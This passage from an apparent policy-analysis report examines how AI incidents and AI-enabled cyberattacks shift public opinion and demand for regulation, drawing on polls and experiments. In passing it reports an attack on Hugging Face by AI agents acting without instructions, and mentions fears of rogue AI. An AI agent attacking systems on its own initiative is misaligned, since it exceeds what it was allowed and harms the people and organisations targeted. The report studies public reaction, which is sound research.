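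Repetition might also have dulled people's reactions to the news, though not among those who never heard it. Pollsters didn't repeat their questions after every disclosure, so nobody can trace this effect from one disclosure to the next. The little evidence available points the other way, since both the negative-impact figure and the share of people who treat AI as a priority rose in September, two months after the story broke.

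A flat average can also hide opposite changes in opinion. Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, almost the same as in late 2024, but it had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Most of this probably had nothing to do with the agents, but the incidents could likewise have alarmed one group while party loyalty reassured another. However, similar shares of Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) favoured strict rules.

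### People who had not heard the story

An incident can only change the minds of people who know about it. If h is the share of the public that has heard of an incident, and d is how many percentage points it raises demand among them, demand in the whole population rises by

h × d

If 30% of people had heard the Hugging Face news, and it raised demand for regulation among them by 10 points, a national poll would rise by only 3 points. Pollsters could easily miss a rise that small, given the margins of error above. A small change in the polls could therefore reflect a large effect on the people who had heard the news.

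The best evidence on what people knew comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, an American research firm. Participants in a dial test turn a dial while they listen to a message to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July, and the second on 13 and 20 August.

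The message in both rounds argued for safety rules on AI. In July, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details of the Hugging Face attack came out between the rounds, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack.

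Most participants had not heard of the attack before their group, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and people began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

This is close to what the theory of signal potential predicts. The participants took one incident as evidence that much worse ones were possible, although they heard of no deaths. The story also persuaded people whom the executives' warnings had not. A conservative might suspect that the head of an AI company has his own reasons to talk about catastrophe, but an incident that has already happened is harder to dismiss.

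The effect on demand for regulation is much less clear. In the first round, participants had already supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" to turn off an AI in a crisis. So the incident seems to have given people a new reason to want rules they already supported. Conservatives were still reluctant about "more regulation" in general but more open to specific measures, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

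The study is weak evidence about the size of any effect. Focus groups are small and don't represent the public, and Engagious gives no figures for how far opinion moved. Engagious was also looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, not testing whether incidents change minds. The second script differed from the first in other ways too. It included an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may be why participants thought of films, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made the August message more convincing.

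The finding that most participants hadn't heard of Hugging Face is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the script. But it reflects awareness in mid-August, before OpenAI and METR published their reports. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the question wasn't about the agents, but the poll suggests that the executives' calls may have reached many people who had missed the incident.

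### Other events in the same weeks

Other AI stories were also in the news when pollsters asked their questions in September. Leaders of major AI companies had called for slower development, and a researcher at Anthropic had publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, had put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%.

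There was also an election campaign. According to *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a report on the Israeli news site Ynet after the November midterms, groups in favour of AI regulation spent $44.4 million on the campaign and groups backing the industry spent $27.9 million. Democrats broadcast no advertisements that mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but in this campaign there were 659, along with 387 that attacked the big technology companies. The report also attributes public alarm to the researcher's resignation and the Hugging Face breach together, and dates the breach to September, two months after it happened. Voters probably merged the two events as well, since a journalist did.

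Most of these events should have made people more worried about AI, and a poll that compares spring with autumn measures their effect together with that of the agent incidents. Since the combined change was small, the agent incidents alone probably didn't add much to demand for regulation, unless something else offset their effect. President Trump may have done so by rejecting calls for more regulation. His argument that the United States had to stay ahead of China may have kept some Republicans from changing their minds.

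However, these events shouldn't all be treated as separate from the incidents. If the agents helped convince executives that AI was moving too fast, and the executives then alarmed the public, part of that alarm is an indirect effect of the agents. Such chains are to be expected under Kasperson and colleagues' framework. Polls taken weeks apart can't separate such an indirect effect from the effect of something unrelated.

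### Concern and salience

People can hold the same opinion as before and care about it more. Salience is how important an issue seems to people compared with other issues, and in 2026 it changed much more than opinion did. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus:

| Date | AI among the top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
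| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

The share tripled in ten months, the largest rise of any issue on the list, while the share who wanted more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. The incidents and the events around them may therefore have made people want politicians to act on an opinion they already held.

Salience and opinion can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose that people who put AI among their top five issues are as likely as anyone else to want more regulation. The share of Americans who both want more rules and consider AI a priority would then be

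0.60 × 0.07 ≈ 4% in December 2025

0.66 × 0.21 ≈ 14% in October 2026

This group more than tripled, almost entirely because AI became more salient. The true figures could be higher, because people worried about AI are probably more likely than others to list it. Polling only on whether people want more regulation would miss most of this growth.

The timing makes it doubtful that the Hugging Face attack caused most of the rise. The August reading came after OpenAI's acknowledgement in July, yet it was only 4 points above December's. The other 10 of the 14 points came between August and October, which fits the executives' calls, the resignation and the campaign better than the first news of the attack. It could also fit a delayed reaction to the agents, as more companies disclosed incidents and more people heard about them. Demand for tougher measures also took weeks to rise after the London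 bombings.

It is also unclear which part of AI people had in mind when they made it a priority. When Navigator asked for the two most worrying effects of AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose the economy and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content. The safety and security category covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI that threatens humanity, so a person who fears phone scams and a person who fears rogue agents would both count towards the 44%.

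AI was still far from the top of the list. In Navigator's October poll, about as many people chose AI as chose crime or taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. Pew Research Center asked 5,062 adults how concerned they were about various parts of the economy, and half were very concerned about the role of AI. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%), and far more about the price of food and consumer goods (73%). AI looks much more important in Pew's figures because respondents could say they were very concerned about every item, whereas Navigator's could choose only five issues.

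The gap is even wider in the November exit polls that Ynet reports, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor in their choice. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI had become far more important to voters in the month since Navigator's survey. The exit polls grouped AI with data centres, which had been the subject of hundreds of campaign advertisements, so many of the 56% may have been voting about electricity bills or noise. A voter who is asked directly about AI can also call it a major factor without ranking it above the price of food.

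## Cyberattacks carried out by people using AI

AI-enabled cyberattacks are harder to rate for dread and novelty than terrorism or an AI agent acting without instructions, because they range from stolen passwords to power cuts. Data theft is familiar and rarely kills anyone, but an attack that shuts down hospitals or the electricity supply can endanger thousands of people at once.

The harm from cyberattacks carried out with AI can vary widely, as two hypothetical attacks show. In the first, criminals use an AI system to find weaknesses in a retailer's network and copy the records of five million customers, including their addresses and card numbers. In the second, the same criminals use the same system to infect forty hospitals with ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays. Doctors can't see test results, ambulances have to drive further, and patients die.

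### How people rate dangers online

For *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues (2017) asked 436 students in Britain and the United States to rate 16 online hazards on seven-point scales much like those of the 1978 study. These are some of the averages:

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.94 | 5.22 | 4.14 |
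| Keylogger (records what someone types) | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Virtual stalking | 5.50 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | 5.45 | 4.78 | 5.26 |
| Zero-day attack (uses a flaw that has no fix yet) | 5.27 | 4.90 | 5.14 |
| E-mail harvesting (collects addresses in bulk) | 4.21 | 3.34 | 5.12 |
| Cookies (let websites recognise visitors) | 3.39 | 2.76 | 3.63 |

Identity theft ranked first of the 16 hazards for both perceived risk and dread, but eleventh for catastrophic potential. Across the hazards' average ratings, perceived risk correlates at 0.94 with dread and at −0.03 with catastrophic potential. An online hazard such as e-mail harvesting can reach millions of people and do very little to each of them, so harming many people at once doesn't suggest mass death the way it does with nuclear power.

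Individual students' answers show a different pattern from the averages. Students who saw more catastrophic potential in a hazard tended to rate it as riskier. Dread had a small negative weight in the model, but the weight turned slightly positive when van Schaik and colleagues removed severity and catastrophic potential. Differences between hazards explained only about 2% of the variation in risk ratings after allowing for other influences.

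People seem to especially dread losing control of their own information. In *Security and privacy in online social networking*, Van Schaik, Jansen and colleagues surveyed 201 British Facebook users, who rated hazards related to controlling how they shared information highest for risk and dread. Yet *The microfoundations of state cybersecurity* notes that people report great concern about cybersecurity but do little to protect themselves. Their concern may be shallow, or they may expect companies and governments to deal with the problem.

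### Attacks on power plants

In *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, Miguel Alberto Gomez and Eula Bianca Villar (2018) studied attacks on infrastructure, which are closer to the hospital attack. They asked students to imagine a country much like another one. Each student read that a cyberattack had hit power plants in the other country, in their own, in both, or in neither. The students then rated how threatening cyberspace was on a ten-point scale.

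Among 120 students without training in computing, the average rating was 4.2 with no attack, 5.7 after an attack on only the other country, and 6.7 after attacks on both. An attack on only their own country didn't raise the rating significantly. Gomez and Villar suggest that students considered such an attack routine because criminals in the story occasionally caused trouble online. A similar attack abroad may have made the danger seem more general.

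In a separate experiment with 112 computing students, the attacks had no statistically significant effect. The researchers take this as evidence that knowledge of the field keeps dread down. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ, and only about 30 students read each version of the story. In addition, what the researchers call dread was measured with a scale of perceived threat.

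### Placing the two attacks

The ratings cover data theft much better than deaths in hospitals, so the placements in this table rest partly on inference:

| Quality | Retailer attack | Hospital attack | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | High for an online risk | Very high | Ratings of identity theft; inference for hospitals |
| Catastrophic potential | Millions affected, probably no deaths | Many lives in danger | Facts of the cases |
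| Novelty | Low | A familiar method with an unusual result | Ratings of data theft; inference for hospitals |
| Involuntariness | High | Very high | Identity theft scored 5.29 out of 7; inference for hospitals |
| Personal control | Some, since customers can replace their cards | Almost none | Inference |
| Intent | Deliberate theft | Deliberate extortion, though perhaps no wish to kill | Facts of the cases |

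Deaths caused by a cyberattack may be hard for the public to see. The American Hospital Association's *Cybersecurity as a Clinical and Governance Imperative* (2025) cites research in which ransomware attacks raised patient mortality by 35 to 41%. If 30 of every 1,000 patients would normally have died, an increase of that size would mean 41 or 42 deaths, 11 or 12 more than usual. Nobody can say which patients would have lived without the attack, and each family may hear only that a very sick relative has died.

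Public reaction could therefore depend on whether journalists find a clear case, such as a patient who died in an ambulance on the way to a second hospital. Without one, the deaths appear only as a statistical estimate months later. By contrast, five million customers are notified by name in letters about their stolen records.

### What people ask for after a cyberattack

*Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (Snider, Shandler and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on regulation. In the study, 1,022 Israelis watched simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure, some of which killed people. Watching a report of an attack increased support for strict cybersecurity rules, and perceived threat helped explain the increase.

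In the experiment, participants who saw a lethal attack were more likely to support requiring the government to warn citizens about cyberattacks, while those who saw a non-lethal one were more supportive of oversight. A non-lethal attack like the one on the retailer might therefore also raise demand for regulation, although theft from a shop is a much smaller event than an attack on national infrastructure. But the experiment was about cybersecurity policy, and people who want stricter security at a retailer don't necessarily want new duties for the company that developed the AI.

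#### When people call an attack terrorism

Data theft can also provoke a stronger reaction than its lack of casualties suggests. For *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) asked 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel whether various attacks counted as cyberterrorism. They used a conjoint experiment, which builds each scenario by picking its features at random. The features were the attacker, method, motive, outcome and target, with between four and seven options each, so there were

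7 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 3,500

possible scenarios. Respondents judged about seven each, for a total of 21,238 judgements. Because chance decides every feature, the researchers can estimate how much each one matters on its own.

People were at least as ready to call an attack cyberterrorism when it released sensitive data to the public as when it caused a major explosion. They were reluctant to use the label when the attacker was either unknown, a lone hacker, or a loose group of hackers. The pattern was similar in all three countries.

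Most people would therefore probably see an ordinary theft if the criminals quietly sold the retailer's card numbers, but the attack might seem much closer to terrorism if they published what customers bought from a pharmacy. People might not call the hospital attack terrorism, because a criminal gang carried it out, but the experiment can't settle this, since none of its outcomes specified deaths. Participants also classified the attacks but weren't asked what should be done about them. Shandler and colleagues point out that calling something terrorism increases fear and anger and lets governments use stronger powers, but those powers are mostly for use against attackers.

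#### Retaliation and surveillance

Deaths seem to matter more for retaliation. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed people in the same three countries television reports of cyber and conventional attacks. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained this effect better than perceived threat did. In the Israeli experiment, perceived threat helped explain support for regulation, so demands for retaliation and regulation may have different emotional sources. After the hospital attack, people who are angry might want retaliation against the gang, while people who expect another attack might want regulation.

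Americans don't treat a deadly cyberattack as equivalent to a bombing. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans' willingness to escalate depended on the means of attack as well as its effects. They were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage.

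*Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* (Snider, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment that compared a cyberattack and a bombing with the same death toll. In March 2021, 163 Israelis entered a virtual railway station. Some saw a train derail and explode, then a news report that blamed seven deaths on either hackers or a bomb. A control group saw the train arrive safely. Everyone then answered two questions about security cameras and state monitoring of private conversations.

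Neither attack significantly changed average support for surveillance. The type of attack affected support only among people who perceived little threat to the nation.

The lack of an average effect is weak evidence because the groups were small. With 59 people in each attack group, the smallest difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was about

2.8 × √(1/59 + 1/59) ≈ 0.52

standard deviations. That is more than three times the average effect of Islamist attacks on political attitudes, 0.16. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of realistic size.

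#### Before and after a real attack

Studies of real cyberattacks are especially useful here because simulated ones end with the experiment. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. They conclude that people interpreted the attack in line with what they already believed about cyberattacks, a tendency known as motivated reasoning.

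If the hospital attack with AI works the same way, people who already fear AI may see it as proof that they were right, while others may see another case of poor computer security. Average opinion could then move only a little, even if the first group became much more determined to regulate AI.

Fear of cyberattacks was also high before AI could carry out much of an attack. According to Shandler and colleagues, Americans told Gallup in 2021 that cyberterrorism was the most critical threat to their country. SecureWorld (2021), a cybersecurity news site, reported a poll from that September in which more than 90% of Americans saw an urgent need to reduce the risk. Because concern was already so high, surveys of general concern could show little increase after either attack.

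### What AI adds for the public

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The campaign counts as an AI-enabled cyberattack because people chose the targets and directed it.

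The estimate matters more for future attacks than for this one. If AI does a share a of the work, and skilled labour is all that limits the attackers, the same number of people can carry out

1 / (1 − a)

times as many attacks. A share of 80% gives five times as many, and 90% gives ten. Real attackers face other limits, such as finding worthwhile targets, so these figures are closer to a maximum. They also don't show whether the group would have failed without AI, which is a separate question, as it is for terrorists.

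Few victims can tell whether AI sped up an attack. A customer whose card number has been stolen gets the same letter whether the theft took people a month or an AI system an afternoon. If AI makes such thefts ten times as common, people may simply get used to them, as they do to road accidents. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (2022) argues instead that frequent minor attacks can gradually destroy voters' faith in institutions that depend on computers. But people who lose this faith could distrust online services without asking for rules on AI.

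The public is more likely to care that attackers used AI when it makes an attack fast or large enough to change the harm itself. Locking the computers of forty hospitals in one morning looks like a new kind of danger rather than the local failure that a single locked hospital suggests, especially if investigators say that five people carried out the attack. This is an inference, since the experiments on cyberattacks described here didn't vary whether the attackers used AI.

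A study of Italian workers suggests that mentioning AI might make a cyberattack seem less familiar and more uncertain. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports how 300 workers, about half of them in the IT sector, rated seven digital hazards. Theft of passwords and other credentials, identity theft and malware had the highest risk ratings, close to the top of the scale, but workers found them familiar and dreaded them only moderately. Generative AI was among the hazards rated least risky, but workers found it the most unfamiliar and uncertain.

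AI may make a cyberattack seem less well understood without making it seem much more dangerous. According to the theory of signal potential, that should make the attack a stronger warning. But unfamiliarity was only weakly related to perceived risk for the seven hazards, and the workers were rating tools such as ChatGPT. Someone who finds a chatbot mysterious may still see a cyberattack carried out with one as an ordinary break-in.

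The espionage campaign can't settle the question either, because the nearest polls were too far apart or came only after its disclosure. Quinnipiac found that concern rose between April 2025 and March 2026, but other news during those eleven months could have contributed to the rise. Navigator Research found in December 2025, only weeks after the disclosure, that very few Americans considered AI a priority for politicians, which suggests that the disclosure had a limited effect.

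People may also have been reassured to learn that Anthropic had found the misuse itself and closed the accounts, much as the chocolate manufacturer found salmonella in its own bars and recalled them. The organisations attacked were also remote from most people's lives, and nobody died.

### A foreign state or an unknown attacker

If investigators trace the hospital attack to a foreign intelligence service, the public has a powerful enemy to blame, and the remedies that come to mind are sanctions, counterattacks and stronger defences. Leffel, in *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response*, finds no consensus in American polls on where cyberattacks belong on the scale of escalation in conventional warfare, so people who agree about the threat may still disagree about the remedy.

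A foreign culprit could even reduce demand for AI regulation. If people conclude that their own country needs better AI to defend itself, they may see rules on its developers as a handicap. President Trump made a similar argument about China in 2026. In the earlier formula D = W × s, the wish to act (W) would be stronger, but a smaller share of it (s) would be aimed at developers.

People could also draw the opposite conclusion. If a foreign state used an American company's AI to attack American hospitals, rules that stop companies from serving such customers would look like national defence. People's reaction may depend largely on whose AI the attackers used, because a country's own regulators can do little about a model that a foreign state built for itself.

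Often nobody knows who carried out an attack. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) tested how sure people need to be of the culprit before they support an economic, diplomatic or military response, using a choice experiment with 2,025 Americans. Its central idea is a threshold of certainty. A simple model shows why the threshold should vary with the response. Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, B the benefit of punishing it if it is, and C the cost of punishing it if it isn't. Someone who weighs these will support the response when

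p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly bombing a country does four times as much harm as rightly bombing it does good, p, the probability that the bombing is justified, has to exceed 80%. The threshold is 50% for a sanction that would do as much harm if mistaken as it would do good if justified.

In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Ryan Shandler, one of the researchers, says that public reactions to a cyberattack can have strong political effects even when nobody knows who was responsible. The article mentions a supposed cyberattack on a water plant in Florida that turned out to be an employee's mistake. Shandler nevertheless thinks voters won't back retaliation after every attack, according to the article.

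Regulating AI developers requires less certainty about the attacker than retaliating does. A law that makes companies watch for misuse could be useful whether the hospitals' attackers were Russian spies or local criminals, as long as they used a company's AI and the company could have stopped them. An unknown culprit might therefore weaken demand for retaliation without weakening demand for AI rules. It might even increase demand for rules if people want to do something and have nobody to punish. No experiment described here has tested this.

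### When demand for AI rules would be weak or strong

People could overlook AI's role in a cyberattack, as they could after a terrorist attack. If the retailer had ignored security updates or the hospitals had run old software, the public would most obviously demand better security at those organisations.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what one has to infer about AI:

| Circumstance | Likely demand for AI rules | Measured | Inferred |
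|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves quietly sell customer records | Weak | People find data theft risky but familiar | They see AI as a detail |
| Thieves publish private information | Stronger | People readily call this cyberterrorism | Some of the anger reaches AI developers |
| Patients die | Stronger, but mixed with other demands | Lethal cyberattacks increase support for retaliation | People also want rules for AI |
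| A few people use AI to attack many hospitals at once | Strong | Generative AI seems unfamiliar and uncertain | People expect larger attacks to follow |
| A foreign state is responsible | Weak if people want to win an AI race, stronger if a domestic company supplied the AI | Americans disagree about how to respond to cyberattacks | National rivalry changes views on AI rules |
| The AI company ignored warnings of misuse | Strong | People blame those who fail to foresee harm that they should have foreseen | The same applies to AI developers |

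The retailer attack would probably add little to demand for AI rules. The hospital attack could add much more if people learn about AI's role while they are still deciding what went wrong.
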